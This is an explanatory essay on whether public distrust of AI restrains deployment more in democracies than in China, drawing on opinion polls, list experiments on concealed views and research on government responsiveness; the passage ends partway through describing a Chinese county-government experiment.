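# Does public distrust slow risky AI more in democracies than in China?

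## The claim that public opinion restrains democracies and not China

Many politicians, executives and commentators conclude that public opinion holds back artificial intelligence (AI) in democracies but not in China. They base this on opinion polls and on China's lack of competitive national elections. In the polls, a large majority of people in China expect AI products to do more good than harm, while only minorities in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands do.

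If public opinion restrains democracies and not China, a democracy that listens to its worried citizens will move more slowly on AI, and AI uses that can hurt people will tend to appear first in China, with fewer conditions. A common argument in Washington against regulating AI relies partly on this claim and would be weaker if the claim were false.

### Who makes the claim, and for what purpose

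David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. As Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, Sacks cited Stanford University figures showing that 83% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39% of Americans. He feared that the United States would lose its lead because of a "fit of pessimism". He was worried about 1,200 different AI laws in the states and a call by Senator Bernie Sanders to stop building data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs.

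The two percentages are real, but they measure general attitudes to AI. They come from an Ipsos poll of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, conducted in April and May 2024, and Capstick (2025) published them in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Someone can agree with that and still object to facial recognition cameras in the street, so the 44-point gap is weak evidence about any particular use. The figures were also about twenty months old when Sacks quoted them, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) again places China among the most optimistic countries.

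Sacks returned to the theme twice that summer. In June he warned that a "moral panic" might lead to "an FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He wanted a single federal rulebook in place of separate state laws. In July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American systems on several tests, Sacks blamed bans on data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

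Each time, Sacks was criticizing regulation, and he explained it by public fear. That explanation fits some of his examples badly. Five weeks before the July post, the AI company Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) that fail independent safety tests. Sacks acknowledged that companies also push for regulation when he complained of "companies seeking regulatory capture" alongside hysteria and fear. The public may support a rule that a company proposes on safety grounds, but the rule's existence does not show that voters demanded it.

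Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had made a similar argument in November 2025, when he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race. He thought "cynicism" about AI was holding back Western countries, including the United States and Britain, according to TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* (2025). He complained more specifically about China's energy subsidies and the "50 new regulations" that might come out of US states, as Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. He softened the prediction the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America".

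Huang had money at stake because the US government would not let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips in China, a market he valued at $50 billion. He had repeatedly lobbied for looser export rules. In *Is China about to win the AI race?*, Nolan (2025) acknowledged that Huang might have a vested interest but gave other reasons to take his prediction seriously, above all China's ability to build and power data centres quickly. Subsidised electricity would favour China even if Americans were as positive about AI as the Chinese.

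The argument predates the current generation of AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats his testimony as an early case of technology companies using competition with China to avoid oversight.

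Other writers see the same public mood but want different policies. Nur Laiq, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that the United States will fall behind China if Americans feel that AI is being imposed on them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried her essay as *美国AI为何可能输给中国？* (2026), or "Why might American AI lose to China?" To involve the public more, she proposes a year-long national dialogue under an independent commission, leading to a national plan backed by legislation. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects AI's unpopularity to force regulation on the United States whatever its leaders prefer, and wants them to design good rules before that happens.

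A broader version of the claim concerns government procedure rather than public opinion. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow describes a "democracy speed gap": elected governments must work through privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight, while an authoritarian government can order a system into nationwide use within days. But she argues that slow procedures also catch errors that a rushed launch would miss. These procedures can delay a launch even when nobody outside government has objected, so a slow launch in a democracy is not by itself a sign of public distrust.

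Chinese state media also draw on the polls. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, suggests practical benefits, familiarity with rapid change and stronger legal safeguards as reasons for the optimism. Xinhua thus partly attributes the public's confidence to regulation, whereas Sacks treats a confident public as an advantage that regulation would waste.

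### The case that China is constrained too

Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disputes the claim about China in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). She describes a common assumption in Washington that China spreads AI through its economy without the constraints of democratic accountability. The Chinese government has set ambitious targets of 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But Scanlon argues that the Communist Party's hold on power rests on a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. Officials also fear strikes, protests and online campaigns. AI that destroys jobs threatens the bargain and risks provoking protests, and she cites court rulings and limits on driverless vehicles as early signs of retreat.

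Scanlon concludes that China's political system may be less capable of disruptive AI adoption than many people assume, but she leaves open whether adoption will slow. But according to *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, a government adviser in Beijing expects the party to put its technological goals above everything else if it has to choose. Scanlon and the adviser could both be right if officials give way on visible local matters but not on the national programme.

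### Four premises

Sacks and Huang speak of AI in general. The question of whether distrust slows *risky* AI needs narrower terms.

Deployment is putting an AI system into public use, rather than building or training it. A brake is the delay, withdrawal or cancellation of a deployment that would otherwise have gone ahead, or a condition placed on it. A use is risky if it can do serious harm to people who have little say in whether to bear that risk. A driverless car can injure a pedestrian, a face-matching system can lead police to the wrong person, an automated system can take away a livelihood, and a frontier model could help someone carry out a large-scale attack. A moratorium on data centres restricts the building of computing capacity for any purpose, so it counts as a brake only if it prevents a particular deployment.

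With these terms, the claim breaks into four premises:

1. People in democracies distrust AI more than people in China do.
2. In democracies, that distrust changes what governments and companies do.
3. In China, public distrust does not change what they do.
4. The brakes that result fall on risky uses of AI.

Even if Chinese and American citizens were equally worried about AI, democracies would still move more slowly if elected governments acted on the worry and the Chinese government ignored it. But Sacks's explanation would then be wrong, because he attributes the difference in speed to a gap in optimism. Persuading Americans to feel better about AI would also do less to close the difference in speed than he supposes.

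The claim fails without its second premise, because distrust can't restrain governments that disregard it. McGuire gives some reason to check that premise, since he calls AI deeply unpopular in the United States but also describes the country as a "zero-regulatory environment". The backlash he forecasts may well come, but a forecast of pressure on governments is not evidence that they have already yielded to it.

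Scanlon's argument bears on the third premise. The familiar case for that premise, made in an article in Lawfare, the legal and security magazine that also published Scanlon, is that the Chinese state suppresses dissent and people have little say over the technological future that others build in their name, while in the United States courts, companies and others outside the federal government shape policy. But people with little say can still have some effect. If Chinese officials withdraw a system because they expect a strike, the two political systems differ in how much public anger restrains them and in how that anger reaches leaders. The amount of distrust in each country then matters a great deal, because a government that responds to anger may still move fast if its public is calm.

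If the fourth premise fails, public opinion slows AI in democracies without making it much safer. People might oppose whatever is large, local and easy to see, and overlook a hazardous model that runs on distant servers. Sacks could then be right that pessimism does harm, and people who rely on public pressure to keep dangerous systems out of use would be mistaken.

Sacks and Huang's argument also depends on the assumption that slower deployment at home means losing to China. This assumption is separable from the rest of the argument. A country could lead in building frontier models while its cities refuse driverless taxis.

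### Public distrust and official fear

A city might suspend a driverless taxi service because residents dislike the cars, because the mayor expects taxi drivers to block the streets, or because the police found a fault in the software. The suspension looks the same from outside in each case, but each reason supports a different view of how the government works.

Public distrust is ordinary people's worry about an AI use or those who run it, whether or not they act on that worry. Officials' fear of unrest is a judgement about what people might do. It can run ahead of public feeling, as when a government restricts something before anyone has complained, or lag behind it, when people are unhappy but officials doubt that they will act. Officials may also worry about hackers, accidents or a model that escapes control, regardless of public opinion. Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could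 backfire* describes technical experts, convened by the Chinese standards body TC260, who are studying dangers far removed from everyday complaints, such as terrorists misusing freely downloadable models.

Even specialists find it hard to tell what motivates Chinese officials. Matt Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026) that officials have begun to worry about job losses, and also about Chinese people worrying about job losses. He told *The Economist* that it is difficult to know whether the elite fears the technology itself or the public anxiety around it. A Chinese decision to slow AI counts against the premise that distrust changes nothing there only if officials are responding to what people feel or to what they expect people to do about it.

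### The governments in the comparison

The Communist Party leadership has final authority over AI policy in China, and several bodies below it divide the work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and has written most of the binding AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it the clear bureaucratic leader in the field but thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond online matters. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has since taken on coordination. Sheehan says the top leaders chose it after ChatGPT's release because they did not want to leave AI mainly to a regulator concerned with control. He is unsure whether the NDRC coordinates the work itself or chairs a small committee of ministries.

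The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecommunications. Sheehan records in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that it joined the CAC, the NDRC and the science ministry in the delegation that China's foreign ministry led to talks on AI with the United States in 2024. The labour ministry handles employment. Local governments put national plans into practice, and cities usually decide where driverless taxis may run. Local governments are also the first to face angry crowds, and their superiors judge them on keeping "social stability", the official term for the absence of unrest, so a mayor can want different things from a technology than a planner in Beijing does.

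"Democracies" is an even looser category. It includes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and South Korea, which differ in both public opinion and law. In the survey that Sacks quoted, 62% of Indians and 46% of Britons saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and South Koreans were among the more excited and less nervous respondents. The EU has a general AI Act that sets requirements by category of risk. South Korea, as Enow describes it, brings officials, technical experts and companies together in an AI council. In the United States, state legislatures have been writing rules that the president is trying to weaken, and he issued an executive order for that purpose in December 2025. Evidence from the United States alone cannot establish how elections affect AI.

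### Four questions for each case

The same three questions apply wherever objections have slowed AI. The first is who objected, which might be the general public, an organised group such as taxi drivers, specialists, a rival company, or officials themselves. The second is how the objection reached the people who decide. It might have reached them through an election, a lawsuit, a council hearing, a petition, a strike, or online anger that censors reported to their superiors. The third is what stopped and for how long, since a permanent ban and a pause of a few months can produce the same headlines.

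The hardest question is whether the deployment would have stopped without public distrust. Companies abandon products that lose money, and regulators suspend systems after accidents. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) also attributes shifts in Chinese policy mainly to economic growth and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. It describes light regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, and looser policy after that while China tried to catch up. A restriction from 2021 may owe more to the crackdown than to any complaint about the product.

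In March 2026 hundreds of people queued outside the Shenzhen offices of the technology company Tencent to have OpenClaw installed, *The Economist* reported. OpenClaw is an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Some users then lost sensitive data, and regulators banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors. The main objectors were officials, who feared hacking and leaks of personal data and had the power to impose the ban themselves. The wider craze faded as users paid to have the program removed. The ban would very probably have come without public pressure, since people had been queuing to get the software. China slowed a risky deployment in this case, but the episode is poor evidence that its government gives way to public distrust.

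## How far the Chinese and Western publics distrust AI

In March and April 2026 the polling company Ipsos again asked people about products and services that use AI, surveying 23,532 adults in 32 countries for the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026. The gap between China and the United States was slightly wider than the one Sacks had quoted. The table gives the share of people in each country who agreed with three statements in the survey.

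| Statement about AI products and services | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| They make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| They make me nervous | 40% | 64% |

Sacks used the first statement, which shows a gap of 47 points. The gap in nervousness, which is closer to distrust, is only 24 points. At least a quarter of Chinese respondents must have been both hopeful and nervous, since the 85% and 40% who agreed with the two statements add up to 125%.

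American opinion is less hostile than the 38% suggests. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans described AI's effect on society today as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

Americans are clearer about AI's speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The result is unlikely to be a fluke, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought it too fast at 63% in February. In AP-NORC's own report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to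 protect workers and keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, which is Sacks's main reason for hurrying. Both polls covered only Americans, so they give no Chinese figure for comparison.

Americans also have little faith in the people who would oversee AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, only 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries charted, where the average was 54%. Pew found more trust when it asked about regulating AI "effectively", with 44% of Americans trusting the government to do so and 47% not. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, more respondents expected federal regulation not to go far enough (41%) than expected it to go too far (27%).

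The Ipsos chart on trust in government leaves out China, so it can't show whether Chinese people trust their regulators more than Americans trust theirs. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 27% of people across 25 countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. But the figure for China mostly reflects the opinions of foreigners.

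### Optimistic democracies

Indians, Indonesians and South Koreans live in democracies and are optimistic about AI, which suggests that democracy does not in itself make people wary of it. Excitement in the 2025 survey was highest in Indonesia and China. Trust in the government to regulate AI was 76% in Indonesia and 65% in India, about twice the American share or more. More than 60% of South Koreans, Indians and Japanese expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, according to Stanford HAI, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs.

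Trust in government regulation of AI also varies among democracies. Only 46% of South Koreans and 32% of Japanese trusted their governments to regulate AI, so a public can expect the technology to bring jobs and still doubt its regulators.

Public opinion also changes without any change in political system. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China. In India, by contrast, concern about AI rose by 14 points in a single year, the sharpest increase anywhere.

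Ipsos says that Britain, Canada and Australia share America's pessimism about AI, so it seems partly a trait of rich English-speaking countries. A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG suggests that income matters outside those countries too. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they used AI regularly at work, and they trusted it at similarly high rates. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and between 40% and 48% trusted it. India and Nigeria choose their rulers in competitive elections, while China and the two Gulf monarchies do not. The online survey overrepresented young, urban and educated people in poorer countries, but the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

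People in poorer or faster-growing countries may like AI more because technology has brought them obvious benefits. Wang Hanyang, a Chinese technology writer quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, thinks these benefits have made Chinese society slow to question technology's downsides. He was speaking from a small town in Yunnan that had got a new highway only a few years earlier. Ipsos attributes Americans' wariness of AI to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from a survey designed to test it.

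The first premise, that people in democracies distrust AI more than people in China do, is therefore too broad. It fits the United States, Canada, Britain and several other Western countries reasonably well, but not Indonesia, where public opinion gives the government little reason to slow AI down.

### Chinese fears about work

Chinese workers are more likely than Americans to think AI will take their own job. In the AI Monitor 2026, 52% of them expected this within five years, up from 43% a year earlier. In the United States the figure was 25%. But 55% of Chinese respondents also expected AI to improve the job market.

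Ipsos found the opposite pattern in the United States, where people are among the most pessimistic about the job market but are less likely than the global average to expect AI to replace them personally.

The Chinese answers are consistent if people expect to lose their present job and find a better one. People might also repeat the optimism they hear from officials when asked about the country, but rely on what they see at work when asked about themselves.

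Two surveys run inside China, both described by ChinaTalk, suggest that many people worry about losing their jobs as well as expecting it. In 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that 71.59% of its young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only the cost of housing and living troubled them more. But the answer combines two worries, so a graduate who feared unemployment for reasons unrelated to AI would have chosen it too.

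Tencent Research Institute, part of the technology company, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents were more anxious about their occupation. The share among all Chinese adults may well be lower, because internet users are more likely than farmers or builders to do work that AI can take over.

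These figures weaken Sacks's description of the Chinese public as confident about AI. Chinese people expect more from AI than Americans do, but more of them also think they will lose their livelihood to it.

### Who answers Chinese surveys

The most reliable way to survey China is to interview a random national sample in person. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) explains that foreign researchers have found this increasingly hard to arrange over the past ten years, and many now pay volunteers to answer questions online. Some volunteers take surveys for a living and rush through them, and some responses come from bots. The real respondents tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and more often belong to the Communist Party.

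Ipsos also polls China online, and its sample similarly overrepresents urban and educated people. Pollsters can partly correct this by giving more weight to the rural or older people they reach. But weighting can't make up for groups that are missing altogether. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs, two minorities that live under especially heavy surveillance.

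It is hard to say whether a perfectly representative sample would be more or less keen on AI. ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that must be done in person, such as factory work or deliveries, compared with 47% in the United States. These workers have less to fear from chatbots than office workers do, but chatbots probably help them less too.

Many Chinese people may not care about AI. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a poor province with many data centres, told ChinaTalk that residents were neither proud of the buildings nor hostile to them. They saw "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us". A survey that asks people to agree or disagree with statements about AI can easily record such indifference as mild approval.

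### Measuring what people conceal

Even a perfect sample would be misleading if people gave false answers. Preference falsification means giving a safe answer in public or in a survey instead of one's real opinion. Fear of punishment is the obvious motive, although Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer in China. He also passes on a warning from the scholar Yasheng Huang that some Chinese respondents treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer, which they could do without being afraid.

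Researchers try to measure falsification with list experiments. Suppose they want to know how many people support the government, and they divide twenty people at random into two groups of ten:

- The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like sport". Each person reports only how many of the three he or she agrees with. The ten answers add up to 15, an average of 1.5.
- The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the government". Its ten answers add up to 21, an average of 2.1.

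Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The difference of 0.6 therefore comes from the fourth statement, so they estimate that 60% support the government. If 90% say yes when asked directly, the researchers conclude that about 30% are hiding a lack of support.

A person in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two statements they accept, but answering "none" reveals that they reject the government. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. The method also assumes that adding the fourth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other three.

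This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With ten people in each group, one more "yes" moves the estimate by ten points. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 0.8), the margin of error is still about seven points either way.

### What the experiments found

Truex cites an experiment in which about 95% of Chinese respondents supported President Xi Jinping when asked directly, but only 65% to 70% did when asked indirectly through a list. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. Support for China's system of government was between 85% and 89% when people were asked directly, but just over 50% when they were asked through lists. Across all the questions about the regime, support measured through lists ranged from about 50% to 70%. The share who said that fear of repression kept them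 from protesting was 8% with direct questions and nearly 40% with lists. The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper limits, because people who suspect surveillance may also give safe answers to lists.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) found similar gaps in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*. They estimated that 16% to 22% of respondents hid their real views, and that wealthy, urban, female and younger people did so most often. They warned that comparisons between democracies and autocracies may be biased if people hide their views more in one than in the other. The comparison of 85% of Chinese with 38% of Americans could be biased in this way.

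Some researchers have found much less concealment. A list experiment that the political scientist Wenfang Tang included in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 showed only 4 points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) contrasts that with gaps of 25 and 28 points in two online studies. In Nicholson and Huang's own experiments, people overstated their trust in the central government, but a majority still trusted it when asked indirectly. The experiments did not find majority support for abolishing the limit on presidential terms, so Chinese respondents will withhold approval from a major decision if the method hides their individual answers.

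The way researchers ran these studies may explain part of the difference. In a face-to-face interview, the interviewer can watch a respondent count on his fingers, which can reveal the answer the list is meant to hide, so Tang's 4 points may be too low. The online figures may be too high for the country as a whole, because online samples contain too many educated, well-off and urban people. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compared four earlier studies and found that these groups were less likely to refuse a sensitive question but more likely to answer it falsely. The political climate has also become more restrictive since 2012, which could have made people more cautious.

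If people in autocracies were afraid of political questions, they would probably skip them more often than people in democracies do. In many autocracies they don't, so Shen and Truex, in *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021), doubted that many citizens there pretend to like governments they secretly despise. But Truex calls China a notable exception, where roughly 10% of people seem uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime. That figure is uncertain, because people may also skip questions they don't understand, as Li and colleagues point out.

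*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, measures trust with a computer test that times how quickly people sort words. The theory is that someone who trusts the government will be quicker to pair it with pleasant words. The Chinese participants showed trust in the government on this test, but it was unrelated to the trust they reported when asked. Much of the trust is probably real, then, even though direct questions measure it badly. But people who have learned all their lives to praise the government might also be quick to pair it with pleasant words, even if they don't trust it.

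Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Party, but that its support is still broad. Nearly all of these results fit that conclusion, since even the lowest estimates put its support at about half the public.

### Whether the same bias affects answers about AI

These experiments covered leaders, institutions and protest, but not AI, so any estimate of how much people conceal about AI is a guess.

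Even if Chinese respondents exaggerated their liking for AI by 28 points, the largest gap that Nicholson and Huang report for trust in the central government, they would still be more hopeful about it than Americans. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks would fall from 85% to 57%, compared with 38% in America, and the share who are excited would fall from 83% to 55%, compared with 33%. But if the same number of people were hiding their nervousness, the share who are nervous would rise from 40% to 68%, slightly above the American 64%.

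A poor sample could add to the error. Suppose the online panel represents only half of Chinese adults, and the true share of that half who see more benefits than drawbacks is 57%. The whole country would be no more positive than the United States only if the share in the other half were 19% or less. That is half the American share, which is hard to reconcile with the indifference in Guizhou.

A correction of 28 points is probably too large. Dai (2014) found in a list experiment in Beijing that people hide their views on some subjects more than on others, and a question about AI products is much less dangerous than one about Xi. Chinese censors also tend to tolerate complaints about the government's performance more than challenges to the Party's right to rule. Most importantly, Chinese respondents say unwelcome things about AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they felt obliged to praise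 it. Half of the workers told Ipsos that AI would take their jobs, and the Party's own newspaper published young people's worries about it.

Chinese respondents probably still exaggerate their optimism about AI to some degree. AI is a national project in China, and the investor Bob Chen told ChinaTalk that the country has convinced its people to see it as a point of pride. Respondents who want to give the expected answer can guess what it is when asked whether AI does more good than harm, but not when asked whether it will take their own job. This could explain why they are so optimistic about the job market and so pessimistic about their own prospects, though they might also answer this way because they really believe that new jobs will replace old ones.

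The bias should be greatest when the question is about the government. Asking Chinese people whether the state will regulate AI responsibly is close to asking whether they trust the Party. If Ipsos published a Chinese figure on that question, it would deserve more suspicion than the 85% does.

Americans are very likely less hopeful about AI than Chinese people are. They may well be more nervous about it too, but that difference is small enough that Chinese respondents hiding their worries could explain it. Chinese people are more pessimistic than Americans about losing their own jobs, and if they are hiding some of their worries, the true gap is even larger.

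A list experiment could settle much of this if its fourth statement were something like "AI does more harm than good". Asking a Chinese sample AP-NORC's question about the speed of development would also help. General questions reveal little about attitudes to facial recognition or the risk of human extinction, and they don't show how strongly people feel or what they would do about it. In the 2020 experiment, only 22% of respondents said, when asked directly, that they would be willing to protest against the government, and many of the others were apparently afraid to. A worker who expects AI to take his job may therefore stay quiet whether or not he accepts it, and local officials can't easily tell from a poll whether he does.

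## How public anger changes policy with and without elections

Officials learn more from a lawsuit, a lost election or a crowd outside city hall than from a poll, because people have to spend time or money, or take a risk, to make themselves heard in these ways. Political scientists use "responsiveness" to mean how much a government changes what it does because of what the public wants or may do. They have measured it for decades, mostly on subjects such as welfare and public spending. Their results are evidence about two of the premises, that distrust changes policy in democracies and that it changes nothing in China.

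### Channels of pressure in a democracy

Elections affect policy largely because politicians anticipate them. A politician who expects to lose votes over a technology can restrict it before anyone has voted. But each vote covers every issue at once, so someone who dislikes facial recognition may still vote for the party that installed it if they like that party's tax policy. Politicians therefore have a strong reason to follow opinion only on the few subjects that decide many votes. Companies and other organised groups have more influence on subjects that voters barely notice.

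One resident with a legal right at stake can sue, and a judge can order the government to stop a project even if most people like it. But the resident has to show that somebody broke a law, and the case can take years.

Many projects also need a permit from a local council or planning authority, which often holds a public hearing before deciding. A few dozen determined neighbours can therefore matter more there than millions of mildly worried people do in a national poll.

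Journalists strengthen all these channels by publishing failures that officials would prefer to hide. Their reports also help people with the same complaint find one another. Unions, trade associations and campaign groups keep up the pressure after newspapers stop covering the story, though companies have such groups too, and theirs usually have more money.

The effect of public distrust depends largely on whether a product needs approval in advance. If the product is legal until parliament forbids it, opponents must assemble a majority to stop it, and the company only has to prevent one. If it needs a permit first, the company must persuade officials to grant it. The same amount of distrust can therefore stop a building that needs a permit but not software that doesn't.

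### How closely policy follows opinion

Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat and the government to a furnace. Most people can't say exactly how much regulation or spending they want, but they can say whether they want more or less than they have. In symbols:

R = P* − P

The public's demand for more policy (R) is the amount people want (P*) minus the amount they have (P). Suppose people want regulation at level 10 and have it at level 6, so R is 4. If the government raises regulation to 9, R falls to 1. People still want level 10, but most of the pressure on the government has gone.

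Policy should then increase after R rises, and R should fall after policy increases. Soroka and Wlezien found both patterns in the United States, Britain and Canada, though more strongly in some policy areas than in others. The second pattern is some evidence that politicians are not simply persuading the public to support their policies. If they were, people would want more of a policy as the government supplied it. The same event, such as a war, could still be changing both opinion and policy.

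The 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast were expressing R, their preference relative to current policy. If the model holds for AI, that share should fall once the government slows AI down, even if nobody likes the technology any better. Strict rules could also calm the public, so some of the Chinese optimism in the polls may come from Chinese regulation, as Xinhua suggested.

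Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion about the United States. Gilens collected survey questions on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support for each among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Because the groups usually agree, all three seemed to matter until he looked separately at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Adoption of those policies followed the views of the affluent and was "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens". In 2014 he and Page found much the same for average voters after accounting for interest groups.

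If they were right, the second premise would be largely false in America, because a worried majority would slow AI only when affluent people or organised interests also wanted it slowed.

The political scientist Peter Enns disagreed, arguing in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, because the policies most popular with one group tend to be popular with the other. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that such agreement is not enough, because people who get their way only when richer people want the same thing have no power of their own.

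In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) goes further and argues that Gilens's data cannot show that politicians ignored anyone. The problem is caused by studying only the policies on which the groups differ. An invented example, with equal numbers of policies in each row, shows why.

| Who likes the policies more | Low-income support | High-income support | Share adopted |
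|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Both among the policies that the rich like more and among those that the poor like more, 20 points of extra support from the poor go with 10 points of extra adoption. This trend disappears if a researcher sorts the policies by low-income support alone. The government then adopts 35% of them at every level of support, so it seems to ignore the poor. (At 50% support, the 45% and 25% average out to 35%.) Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

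Two opposite accounts of politics would each produce every number in the table's last column. In the first, politicians listen only to the rich, and adopt policies at a rate of 10% plus half of high-income support. In the second, they listen only to the poor, and adopt policies at a rate of half of low-income support, while lobbyists add 20 points to the chances of whatever the rich prefer. Enns thinks such accounts are similarly hard to tell apart in the real data, because the views of middle-income and affluent Americans have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together.

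In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle-income group took the same side on 1,594 of 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The government adopted 37% of the new policies that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle-income group favoured. Both groups therefore lost most of the time when only they wanted change, which helps a company whose product is already legal.

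Enns also compared the whole public with 43 interest groups. Public and business support both predicted policy adoption. The estimate for the public was larger, at 3.11 against 2.37 on a common scale, but chance could explain the difference.

None of this rules out the power of billionaires, since a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, the interviewer objected that the rich do seem to rule, and that people have always understood such headlines as relative claims. The interviewer also pointed out that wealthy backers' money had failed to get Andrew Cuomo elected mayor of New York.

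The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. American policy tends to move with public opinion, but organised business also influences it, and many popular proposals fail. Gilens's data end in 2002, before today's AI companies became powerful lobbyists, so the public could have less influence relative to business on AI policy than on the policies he studied.

### How complaints reach Chinese officials

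A Chinese mayor's promotion depends on superiors who judge him on social stability, so he has a reason to fear a strike even if he doesn't care what the strikers think.

Every main level of government in China accepts petitions, including complaints about the level below. Residents who get no answer in their county can travel to the provincial capital or to Beijing, which embarrasses the county's leaders. Those leaders may settle the complaint to prevent the trip, or send people to bring the petitioners home.

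Complaints also arrive online. After a 2007 national order on open government, most counties set up websites with forums where residents can write to officials. Staff summarise the complaints, often weekly, for the county's chief executive and its party secretary. Censors and internet companies also watch social media for surges of interest in a subject.

Leaders in Beijing benefit from complaints about their subordinates, who might otherwise hide bad news. Truex notes that Chinese people generally trust the central government more than local officials, and that the centre presents itself as virtuous and blames local corruption when policies go wrong. The centre can therefore cancel an unpopular local project without admitting that its own policy was wrong.

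### An experiment with county governments

To find out which of these pressures matter, Chen, Pan and Xu (*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, 2016) wrote to 2,103 county governments through their online forums. Each message came from a fictitious man who said he and his wife had lost their jobs. He was supporting a sick mother and a son at school, and his residents' committee had told him he was not eligible for the state's minimum income benefit. He asked the county for help.

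About a quarter of the counties received only this request. The researchers added one of three things to the others, choosing at random:

- **A hint of collective action**, meaning people acting together: others nearby had the same problem, and if the county couldn't help they would work out what they could do together.
- **A threat to complain**: he would have to report the matter to higher officials.
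- **A claim of loyalty**: he was a long-standing member of the Communist Party and had always followed its leadership.

They then checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

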